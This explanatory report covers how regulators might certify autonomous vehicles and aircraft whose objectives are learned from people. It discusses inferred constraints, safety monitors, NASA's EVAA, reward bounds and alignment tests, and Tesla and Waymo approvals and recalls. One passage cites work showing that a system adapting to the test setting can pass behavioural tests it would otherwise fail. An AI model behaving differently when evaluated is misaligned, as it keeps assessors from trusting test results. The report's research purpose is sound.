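Keeping the same filter in training and use can work very well when the goal is clear. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. Their robots had the highest win rate in simulation against eight other methods of safe training, and also performed well in tests against a human opponent. But the researchers had themselves defined unsafe behavior as falling, leaving the field or causing a collision, and had written a rule that blamed a collision on the robot closing faster on the other.

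### Limits inferred from demonstrations

If engineers cannot write down a limit, they can try to infer it from people who respect it. The usual method, inverse constraint learning, starts from a known reward function and looks for rewarding behaviour that the demonstrators avoided. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a learned model of the vehicle to generate behaviour that resembles the demonstrations but would have scored higher. The method treats the fact that the demonstrators did not behave this way as evidence that something forbade it, so nobody has to drive dangerously to produce examples of what is forbidden. In simulation, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that also learn from fixed data.

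A reward function that counts only time would favour rolling through the stop line, so the seventy drivers who stopped suggest that there is a constraint there. But the same reasoning can produce bad constraints if the reward function leaves something out. Drivers brake gently because passengers dislike being thrown forward. If the reward function omits comfort, the method could infer that hard braking is forbidden, and a monitor enforcing that limit would block an emergency stop.

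The thirty drivers who rolled through cause a different problem. These methods assume that every demonstration satisfies the constraint, so if the developers include those drivers, their demonstrations count as evidence that rolling is allowed. To exclude them, the developers must already know the rule they are trying to infer.

Zhang and colleagues assume in their main setting that the reward function is known and the demonstrators are close to optimal. When a component's objective is inferred, the reward function is unknown. Developers who estimate both the reward and the constraint from the same recordings have to decide which of the two explains each of the drivers' actions.

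Even perfect inference may not recover the limit people had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver avoiding trees. A safe driver avoids both hitting a tree and entering any state from which hitting one is inevitable, so the demonstrations are consistent with either limit. The paper proves that, with ideal data and computation, the inference method recovers the larger set, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable. Simulations of two vehicles, one agile and one sluggish, approximately confirmed this using about 200 demonstrations.

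The states outside that set are exactly the recoverable states that a monitor needs, but they depend on the demonstrator's vehicle. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 16 metres, while a lorry braking at 3 m/s² needs 32. If engineers used the recoverable set learned from cars for a lorry, the monitor would still accept a speed of 50 km/h at 20 metres from an obstacle, too close for the lorry to stop. With a limit learned from lorries, a car would brake much earlier than it needs to. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several kinds of vehicle and keeping only the states that are forbidden for all of them, which should come closer to the trees themselves.

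Yang and Sibai built a complete safety filter by starting with a reference controller that ignores safety and treating experts' departures from it as signs of danger. In four simulated tasks, their filter performed about as well as one trained on correct safety labels. But the demonstrations came from controllers with a known safety limit, not from people with mixed motives, and there is no proof that the neural filter is correct. Yang and Sibai also had to choose the score above which a state counts as unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across tasks.

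If Â is the inferred constraint set, a perfect simplex monitor guarantees that the vehicle stays in Â, but not that Â lies inside A, the set people actually meant. The ambiguity that affects inferred reward functions therefore also affects the monitor, the part of the system that assessors are supposed to be able to trust.

A planner and a monitor that learned from the same recordings may have the same ambiguity in their goals. If the recorded drivers rolled over stop lines, for example, both may allow it. This risk is like that of shared sensors, which the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also warns about.

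Inference is more useful for proposing limits than for setting them. *ILCL* (2025) infers constraints as logical formulas about the order of events, which could express a rule like "stop before crossing". An engineer can read such a formula, correct it and adopt it as a requirement. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and end points for new demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about the constraints as much as possible. Once a person has approved an inferred constraint, the monitor is again enforcing a written limit, and the limit's origin matters much less.

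### NASA's hand-written ranking

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a software framework for autonomous aircraft that grew out of Auto GCAS, is an example of writing the priorities down from the start. NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project* describes deterministic systems with higher authority than the learning parts, so that the learning parts can be certified to a lower level.

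EVAA has separate monitors for hazards such as terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. Mark Skoog of NASA explained in Aviation Week's podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single monitor for all hazards would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was checking. But separate monitors can require opposite manoeuvres, for example when an aircraft is on one side and a hillside on the other.

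Each monitor therefore calculates the consequence of not getting control, and a component called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence. The weights come from "rules of behaviour", which a regulator or another authority supplies. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog say these rules cover when safety should come before the mission and when human life should come before the vehicle.

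For example, a regulator might weight hitting a crewed aircraft at 100, losing the drone at 10 and abandoning a delivery at 1. A drone caught between an airliner and a hillside would then avoid the airliner and risk hitting the hill. Anyone can read those weights and object to them. They can also see that the Moral Compass uses the highest single weight instead of adding weights together, so it would give priority to avoiding one hazard weighted 100 over two weighted 60 each.

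None of this makes the weights correct. Skoog acknowledged that people's morals may differ and stressed that the architecture does not dictate the weighting. The ranking matters only once a monitor requests control, so it does not determine how a learned planner should fly the rest of the mission. If a developer inferred the weights from pilots' past decisions, the Moral Compass would apply them just as reliably, including any mistakes in the inference. EVAA rightly requires somebody with authority to choose the weights and answer for them.

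EVAA's influence on standards has been greater than its use in flight. According to Hook and Skoog, ASTM set up a working group to capture the idea, and that group produced the first edition of F3269. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) records that the pandemic made the team switch from flight tests to linked simulators. Warwick, in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software*, reports that NASA has delivered a version to other agencies for possible use.

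The table applies these results to a vehicle with a learned goal. Each "yes" still depends on the simplex proof's usual assumptions about the vehicle, its sensors and its timing.

| Claim | Can a monitor support it? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stays within a written, measurable limit | Yes | The proof covers every policy |
| It still does so after developers retrain the planner | Yes | The monitor does not depend on the planner |
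| The car stops at every stop line | On conditions | Someone writes the stop rule, and the car detects the line |
| The vehicle chooses the lesser harm when every option is harmful | On conditions | Someone ranks the harms |
| The vehicle respects a limit inferred from people | On conditions | The inferred limit matches the intended one and suits this vehicle |
| The planner would be safe with the monitor off | No | It may have come to depend on the monitor |
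| The planner trades delay against danger as people would want | No | The monitor does not judge choices within the limits |
| The inferred objective is the right one | No | The proof would hold for any objective |

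## Which methods test the inferred objective itself?

Five kinds of research method could test all or part of an inferred objective. Assessors could bound how badly a policy might do by the standards of the people it learned from, test it on a few well-chosen cases, or measure how far its reward function is from another one. They could also check its behavior against ranked rules or examine the network's internal workings. All five methods need a trusted reference for what people want, which is what is in doubt. Most of the evidence for them comes from small simulated problems.

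### Bounding the possible loss

An assessor who does not know the right reward function can still ask how much a policy might lose under each plausible one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Assume a rule for how people choose, usually that they pick better actions more often, and use it to work out how probable each reward function is, given the demonstrations.
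2. Draw many reward functions R according to those probabilities.
3. For each one, calculate the policy's shortfall, V*(R) − Vπ(R). V*(R) is the expected total reward of the best possible policy under R, and Vπ(R) is that of the policy under test.
4. Sort the shortfalls and report a high quantile, such as the value that 95 per cent of them do not exceed.

Because the sample is finite, the method reports a value slightly above the sample quantile. With 1,000 samples, it reports the 961st smallest shortfall instead of the 950th, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the figure does not understate the true quantile.

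The planner at an empty junction gives a small example with three candidate reward functions. All three deduct one point per second of delay, and a full stop adds four seconds. They differ only in the penalty for crossing the line without stopping, which is 3, 5 or 6 points. The engineer initially treats them as equally likely. Seven of ten recorded drivers stop. If the noise in drivers' choices has a scale of one point, the chance that a driver stops is σ(penalty − 4), or 27, 73 and 88 per cent under the three candidates. Multiplying the chances of the ten observed choices under each candidate, then rescaling the three results to add up to 1, gives the probabilities in the table.

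| Penalty for crossing without stopping | Probability given the recordings | Shortfall of a planner that rolls | Shortfall of a planner that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 74.7% | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 24.0% | 2 | 0 |

The 95 per cent bound for the planner that rolls is 2 points, because shortfalls of 0 and 1 together have a probability of only 76 per cent. The bound for the planner that stops is 0, but it would be 1 at 99 per cent, because there is a 1.4 per cent chance that drivers care so little about the line that stopping wastes their time.

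The bound depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the engineer sets the noise at 0.2 points instead of 1, nearly all the probability moves to the 5-point penalty, and the bound for the rolling planner falls from 2 to 1 with no change in the recordings. Brown and Niekum found the same weakness in simulation. When demonstrators acted at random a fifth of the time but were modeled as nearly perfect, the bound was often lower than the true loss.

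The method was tested on 200 random grid worlds, which are small maps where the penalty for each kind of terrain has to be inferred. With a suitable noise setting, the bound held in 98 per cent of cases, and nine demonstrations were enough to make it fairly tight. An older type of guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match what this method achieved with one.

Brown and Niekum also ranked three policies in a simple motorway simulation, using one recording of safe driving. They compared their sampling-based bound with a simpler worst-case bound, which depends only on how often the policy and the recorded driver were in each lane or in a collision.

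| Policy | Average collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | Sampling-based bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last because the recorded driver used all the lanes. The sampling-based bound ranked the policies correctly from only one recording. But it gave 0.85 to a car that never crashed and 1.09 to one that crashed nearly 14 times on average, so an assessor could not easily use it to set a pass mark.

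Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the figure easier to interpret by dividing the shortfall by the gap between the best policy and a random one. A result of 0.1 means the policy falls short of the best one by a tenth of that gap. For a car, 0.1 is still a weak standard. If a random driver would crash on every trip and crashes dominate the score, a planner at 0.1 could crash on one trip in ten.

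Eleven people also tried the method, giving demonstrations in a grid world and a simulated driving task. It stopped requesting demonstrations once it had inferred with enough confidence that the shortfall was below 0.3. To reach that point, it needed demonstrations in about a quarter of the states. Participants rated the resulting policies above 4 out of 5 on average, though not significantly higher than those from simpler stopping rules. About 14 per cent of their grid-world demonstrations and 8 per cent of their driving demonstrations were mistakes, measured against reward functions they had been given or had designed themselves.

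*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) provides a version for developers who have comparisons instead of demonstrations. It produces a lower bound on the policy's expected reward. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to choose which demonstrations to request next. Choosing demonstrations this way cut the number needed by about 13 per cent in Trinh and colleagues' experiments.

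For certification, the method comes closest to meeting EASA's objective for quantifiable bounds on generalisation. It measures loss by what the demonstrators probably wanted instead of counting departures from their driving. It could also expose the gap left by recording only at busy junctions, provided that the engineer included empty junctions in the calculation. Reward functions that penalise crossing the line would remain plausible, so a planner that ignores the line would get a high bound on its loss.

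The bound covers only the reward functions that the engineer included. If the right penalty in the example were 20, rolling would lose 16 points, even though the bound is 2. Because the assumptions are written down, an assessor can ask for a wider range of penalties and see how the result changes. That helps if the penalty is too small, but not if everyone forgot a consideration.

### A short test for any planner

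In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a "driver's test" to determine whether an artificial agent is good enough without working out its exact reward function. They count an agent as aligned if, under the tester's reward function, it falls short of the best possible performance by at most a chosen ε in every state. They aim to find the smallest set of questions that rarely passes a misaligned agent or fails an aligned one.

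Suppose the tester thinks crossing the line is as bad as a five-second delay. The first test question gives the planner a choice between stopping, which loses four seconds, and rolling over the line. The second gives it a choice between waiting twenty seconds behind a stalled van and crossing the line to get round it. The tester would stop in the first case and cross in the second. If the planner weighs only delay and line crossing and gives the same answers, its penalty for crossing must be between 4 and 20 seconds. A planner with a penalty of 15 seconds would pass, but it would wait ten seconds where the tester would cross, so the questions must cover every trade-off that matters in the operational design domain (ODD).

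With more features, each question rules out a region of possible weights, and a standard optimisation method can remove questions that rule out nothing new. In one small grid world, two questions were enough to prove that an agent was aligned.

The proof assumes that the agent chooses the best action under some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the agent shares with the tester. The tester must also be able to ask for the weights, the values of particular states, or preferences between whole trajectories. If the tester can only observe actions, exact verification is impossible, because the agent might act differently the next time it is in the same state. Actions are usually all a tester can observe of a planner trained by imitation, and the planner may not have a reward function. Brown and colleagues suggest approximate tests for such agents, such as checking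 the states where a wrong action would do the most harm.

Their most relevant experiment used simulated driving. A simulated person with a known reward function answered 100 questions, and the researchers distilled one set of answers into a six-question test that classified every planner correctly. A version based on real people's answers was 72 per cent accurate. That is not accurate enough to justify approving a car, though the researchers presented this version only as an initial pilot.

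The method is attractive for certification because the same test works on any planner, so an authority could repeat it with little effort after each retraining, much like the confirmatory tests in the UN rules. But the tester has to know the right answers. When people cannot write down their reward function, the researchers infer one from their preferences, which brings back the ambiguity the test was meant to resolve. Still, people may find it easier to choose between two manoeuvres than to write down weights, and the authority can decide which people to ask.

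An agent may also behave differently in a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot uniquely establish alignment if the system adapts to the test setting. A driving planner could do this without any intent to deceive, because a simulator looks different from a street. Drawing the questions from ordinary traffic recordings would reduce that risk.

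### Measuring the distance between reward functions

A fitted reward function can also be compared directly with another one. Subtracting their scores is misleading, because functions with very different numbers can recommend the same behaviour. For example, suppose one function adds a point for each metre towards the destination and takes it back for each metre away. Every route between the same two places then collects the same bonus, so the bonus does not change which route is best. The general form of such a harmless change, called potential shaping, is

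R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the car moves from state s to state s′ by action a, γ discounts later rewards, and Φ assigns a number to each state.

A reward distance removes these differences, rescales both reward functions to a common size and measures what is left. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the first such measure, EPIC, and proved that a small distance limits the loss from training on one function when the other is right.

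EPIC is less reliable for learned functions because it compares their scores for jumps between all pairs of states, including impossible ones, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned function's scores for such jumps are close to meaningless, because its training data contained nothing like them. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) introduced DARD, a measure that uses a model of how the world changes to limit the comparison to roughly possible moves. The researchers, most of whom worked at the Toyota Research Institute, noted that the usual check, training a policy on the fitted function and watching what it does, is often prohibitive in driving. Their own tests used simulated navigation and a simulated robot arm.

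Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proved the strongest result. If two reward functions are a distance d apart, then any change of policy that looks like an improvement under the second can cost at most

U × (best score − worst score) × d

under the first, where U is a constant and the scores are those of the best and worst policies under the first function. They also proved a matching lower bound, so a large distance always means that some apparent improvement would be costly. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one version of their distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, against 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

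Estimates are less accurate in continuous environments. In a simulated arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The estimate for a function that rewarded the opposite behaviour was 1.71, so the ranking was still correct despite the inaccurate values. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also notes that calculating EPIC exactly requires every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

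These distances require the true reward function for comparison, which is a drawback. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them particularly for data sets that contain the true rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how two functions rank a varied set of trajectories, but this measure also uses a known function as its reference.

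However, the distance can be useful even when the true reward function is unknown. A manufacturer that refits its reward function to new ratings could measure how far the new version is from the old one, and an authority could require a fresh review above a set distance. The manufacturer could also fit separate functions to raters in two cities and measure how much they disagree. These measurements would not show that the original function was good, but they would help control changes after approval, where the Dutch proposal for AI management systems would let the manufacturer decide the new balance between delay and danger.

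### Do benchmark scores predict conduct?

Language-model developers face a similar problem with reward models, networks that score written answers. They usually test these models on answers that people or other checks have already marked as right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

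The best model tested averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 96.7 per cent on safety questions but only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions, such as to answer without using a particular letter.

How well such scores predict behavior depends on how developers use the reward model. Across 113 reward models used only to choose the best of 16 finished answers, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the result. When reward models served as the target for reinforcement learning, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest scorers did worse, apparently because they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained.

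Two benchmarks suggest that a reward model's test score can poorly predict results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models capture individual tastes. Its ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, and two rival benchmarks had lower correlations. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy on labels only weakly predicted the trained model's performance, while a score that also checked the reward model's stated reasons had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with that performance.

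The same lesson applies to planners. Training can lead a policy into cases that no benchmark contains, as it did with the feeding robot. A driving benchmark would be good evidence about a reward function that chooses between ready-made manoeuvres, but weaker evidence about one used to train a policy. Checking reasons looks promising, but a planner's reward function normally outputs only a number. Even a good driving benchmark would need people to decide which manoeuvre is right in each case, so it would be best used to qualify the reward function as a tool, with the authority choosing those people.

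### Auditing a planner against ranked rules

Assessors can write the reference down instead of inferring it, for example as a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, used rulebooks to specify how its cars should behave, according to *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists traffic law, local culture and consumer expectations as possible sources of rules.

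Each rule has a measure of how badly a trajectory violates it. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks first, stopping at the line second and saving time third. The planner rolls over the line at 10 km/h, while an alternative trajectory stops and loses four seconds. Neither hits anything, so the comparison depends on the stop-line rule, and the alternative is better however long the delay. Without access to the network, an auditor could run this comparison on thousands of the planner's recorded trips and look for cases where a better trajectory was available.

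A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked, such as comfort and clearance from parked cars. If one trajectory is better on comfort and the other on clearance, neither ranks above the other. This shows an assessor which trade-offs nobody has decided.

Researchers translate traffic law into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites existing translations of rules for motorways and junctions. Software can then calculate how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule. If the rule requires 1.5 metres of clearance, a pass at 1.9 metres scores +0.4 and one at 1.2 metres scores −0.3. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses such scores but does not reward extra margin once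 a vehicle meets the legal requirement, so the vehicle can then optimise its own objectives.

This method fits certification best because it produces requirements that an assessor can trace and verify. It would also supply direct evidence for the UN duty to obey traffic rules. But translating a law involves interpretation, just as writing the monitor's stop rule did. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) warns that a catalogue of formal rules produced directly from the law loses the link to the assumptions behind that interpretation, and that ISO 21448 explicitly requires this link. Developers can meet that objection by recording the interpretation beside each rule, which is tedious but routine.

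The right order can also change with the situation, which is a harder problem. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts rules into groups and changes their priority by context. At a busy junction, hesitation confuses other drivers, so rules about being predictable take higher priority. Somebody has to write down when each order applies, and that list could grow very long. An audit can tolerate an incomplete list better than a planner can, because the planner still has to drive in situations the list doesn't cover, while the auditor just has nothing to report.

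### Looking inside the network

In the simple junction model, four planners behaved identically on the recordings, but an assessor could tell them apart by reading each planner's weight on the stop line. Interpretability research tries to make something like this possible for large networks.

The runway detector that Valentin and colleagues trained is the closest example in aviation. The network describes each small patch of an image with 384 numbers. The researchers expressed these descriptions as combinations of 512 recurring patterns, using at most eight for any patch. They then checked how often each pattern appeared in four sources of runway images that differed in visual style. They labelled the half of the patterns with the steadiest rates "contentful", because they expected features of the runway itself to appear in every source, and called the rest "stylistic". The contentful patterns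 they inspected responded to features such as runway markings and the horizon.

About 82 per cent of the network's reliance was on contentful patterns, but this score did not separate it from a worse network. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80 per cent even though its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. The labels could also be wrong if all four sources share some irrelevant feature, such as clear skies.

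The researchers also built a run-time monitor that checks whether enough of the expected patterns are present. Given one image with a runway and one without, it ranked them correctly 96 per cent of the time, using 34 of the 512 patterns. The monitor responds to EASA's guidance on monitoring a model's internal representation of the situation, which input and output checks do not cover.

All of this concerns perception. The detector learned from labels with correct answers, and the study did not examine any system's objective. To test a planner's objective in the same way, researchers would have to find the internal features that drive its choices, then alter them and show that its behaviour changes as expected. Valentin and colleagues leave such causal tests to future work even for the runway detector. If the tests worked on a planner, an assessor could learn that it brakes for traffic and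 ignores the stop line, without having to observe it at an empty junction. The assessor would still need a rule about stop lines to call that a fault.

### Where the reference comes from

| Method | Reference for what people want | Most realistic use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on loss | Demonstrations, plus an assumption about how people choose | Simulated driving, with eleven human demonstrators |
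| Alignment tests | The tester's reward function or stated preferences | Simulated driving, with a pilot using human answers |
| Reward distances | Another reward function, ideally the true one | Simulated robots |
| Reward-model benchmarks | Answers already marked as right or wrong | Language models |
| Ranked rules | Rules and priorities that people wrote | nuTonomy's self-driving cars |
| Interpretability | A perception task with known answers | Runway images from simulators and satellites |

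Of these methods, only ranked rules have been used in real vehicles, and nuTonomy used them to specify how the vehicles should drive, not to audit a learned planner. None of the other methods appears to have been used to test the objective of a real aircraft or car.

The need for a reference is a serious objection to these tests, but it does not make them worthless. Conventional certification also depends on people to judge whether a requirement is right. These methods can break a vague question about what drivers want into smaller ones that people can answer, such as which of two manoeuvres is better or which rule comes first. The reference should be independent of the training data. If the same taxi drivers supply the recordings and answer the test questions, a good result shows only that the planner is consistent with taxi drivers. Testing against driving instructors chosen by the authority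 would be more informative, though they may also disagree with each other.

No standard or draft described so far appears to name any of these methods as a way to show compliance, but several leave room for them. EASA asks for bounds on generalisation without prescribing how to calculate them, and the UN rules let a manufacturer choose much of the evidence in its safety case. In the United States, an aircraft applicant could propose one of these methods in an issue paper, where the FAA would decide whether the reference was good enough for that component.

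## What do road approvals and crash records show?

Road approvals and crash records show how much recorded harm a driving system has caused in the conditions where it drove and with the supervision it had. They show much less about the objective it learned. Tesla's driver-assistance system and Waymo's driverless taxis are the best cases because both use learned planners and have driven many millions of miles on public roads.

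### What the companies have disclosed about training

When the Netherlands approved Tesla's system, the company described it as "trained on billions of kilometers of real-world driving data" (Electrek, 2026). According to Tesla's release notes for an earlier version, a single neural network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving. These descriptions sound like imitation learning, but Tesla does not appear to have published its training objective, how it chose the drivers, or how much it adjusts the trained network with a reward.

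Waymo's December 2025 account mentions a separate safety layer and describes a learned critic that identifies poor driving so the company can train on better alternatives. Waymo's planner therefore probably does more than copy recorded driving. The company also does not appear to have published how its training weighs delay against danger.

An outsider can draw only limited conclusions from any one incident. A car that runs a red light may have misread the signal, relied on an old map, followed a badly written rule or picked up a habit from human drivers, and someone watching from the pavement can't tell which.

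### A rolling stop that nobody learned

The cause of one well-known violation is public. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because a feature let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla's engineers had specified when the car could do this. The conditions included that the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction and that every road into it had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

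Tesla programmed the rolling stops behind this recall, so the cars did not learn them from people, although the thirty drivers at the stop line did much the same thing. Engineers wrote a requirement, the cars met it, and the requirement was wrong, which is an ordinary failure of validation. Tesla could also fix it in an ordinary way, by switching the feature off. If a planner has learned to roll through stops from recordings, there is no feature to switch off, and retraining it to stop may change how it drives elsewhere.

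### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, as Tesla then called its system. The main rules were those of UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that help a driver steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. (The UN regulations of June 2026 concern cars that drive themselves, so they did not apply.)

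Because the system did not fully comply with Regulation 171, RDW also used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, a procedure for new technology that existing rules do not allow. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, lists hands-off driving and how the system adapts its speed to context among the departures from current rules. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the European Commission has to check that such a system offers an equivalent level of safety.

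To assess equivalence, RDW compared data from test vehicles that had driven in Europe using FSD Supervised with data from recent Tesla models without the system, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. This is a sensible comparison because it holds the make of car roughly constant. However, it doesn't control for the driver, and people in test vehicles may pay more attention than ordinary owners.

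The published evidence describes the amount of testing in some detail:

- RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, on test tracks and public roads, over more than 3,000 hours.
- It used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. Electrek's figure at the time of approval was 1.6 million.
- Tesla documented more than 400 compliance requirements, and its programme included over 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers.

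The test results are mostly secret. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reported that the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested confidentiality in 2024. RDW explains that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. That is a fair reason to withhold source code, but a weaker reason to withhold a comparison of crash rates.

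The secrecy made a dispute in June hard to settle. *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Tesla had given RDW its published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW replied that the data were not misleading, that it had checked how Tesla collected them, and that its experts had reviewed the statistical analysis. RDW may well be right, but nobody outside can repeat the calculation.

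RDW also softened its conclusion, calling the system safer than other driver-assistance systems in April but only "at least as safe" in June. Both times it cited strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. RDW therefore approved a planner together with an attentive person, and its case depends heavily on keeping that person attentive.

American evidence casts some doubt on this. Popa describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. Some owners fool the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. A monitoring system has to handle such tricks, though they may not work in the Netherlands, since RDW stresses that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable.

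### How much speeding should a car be allowed?

Other European countries could accept the Dutch approval without testing the system themselves. Five had done so by September, and Finland approved it in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). By early December, about a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands.

France and Germany objected partly because the approved system could exceed the posted limit by up to 50 per cent. In November RDW approved a lower maximum of 10 per cent, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). In a 50 km/h zone, that reduces the system's top speed from 75 to 55 km/h. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop from 75 km/h and 19 metres from 55 km/h.

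Jakobi adds that the margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The system also warns inattentive drivers earlier, and Tesla has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving.

Two competent regulators looked at the same product and disagreed about how it should trade off speed, law and danger. More test driving could not have resolved that disagreement, so somebody had to set a maximum. They did not need to find out whether any of the speeding was learned, because a written maximum works either way.

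EU countries are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi writes that the national approvals will lapse after six months if the vote fails.

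### American investigations of Tesla

Tesla sold the American version under self-certification, so NHTSA's scrutiny came afterwards. On 7 October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars with FSD switched on. It had found 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among about 2.9 million cars (NHTSA, 2025). Most of the reports described cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Public complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by 3 December, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions.

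Some of the cars had apparently stopped completely at a red light and then driven into the junction. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. These facts don't establish the cause, because a car that stops and then goes may have misread the signal after stopping, and a problem at one junction could come from an unusual arrangement of lights or a map error.

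In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. For every crash, Tesla must supply a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must cover what signal the car detected, whether the detection was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. If a log shows a correctly detected red light and a plan to cross anyway, the fault is in the planning. Investigators would still have to examine the training to establish that the planner had learned this from human drivers.

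Tesla classes FSD as a system that needs a fully attentive driver, so NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning and time to step in. Like RDW, NHTSA is assessing the planner and the driver together.

Three other matters show how varied these proceedings are.

| Subject | Date | What NHTSA had recorded |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in fog, glare and other poor visibility | Opened October 2024, upgraded March 2026 | Nine crashes, one death |
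| How Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel | Opened September 2026 | About 1,000 vehicles, no incidents listed |
| Tesla robotaxis speeding in active school zones | Petition opened October 2026 | Four reports, no crashes |

Electrek reports that NHTSA upgraded the visibility case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, and was also examining six more incidents. The Cybercab audit concerns how Tesla declares that the car meets federal standards, which do not cover the planner's choices. The school-zone petition is the most relevant to inferred objectives, since human drivers often speed near schools too. But it is based on a few reports, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate.

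### Waymo's recall, its freeway ban and its crash rate

In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 such cases that school year, some of which happened after Waymo had changed its software. The cars may have learned this from American drivers, who also pass stopped school buses illegally, or they may have misjudged what the buses were doing.

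A larger setback followed on 11 November 2026, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly entered active roadworks, and that one tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers both of Waymo's permits, for commercial service and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

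Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, for the second time that year. It operated in 13 areas in total (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so most of them had never had freeway rides.

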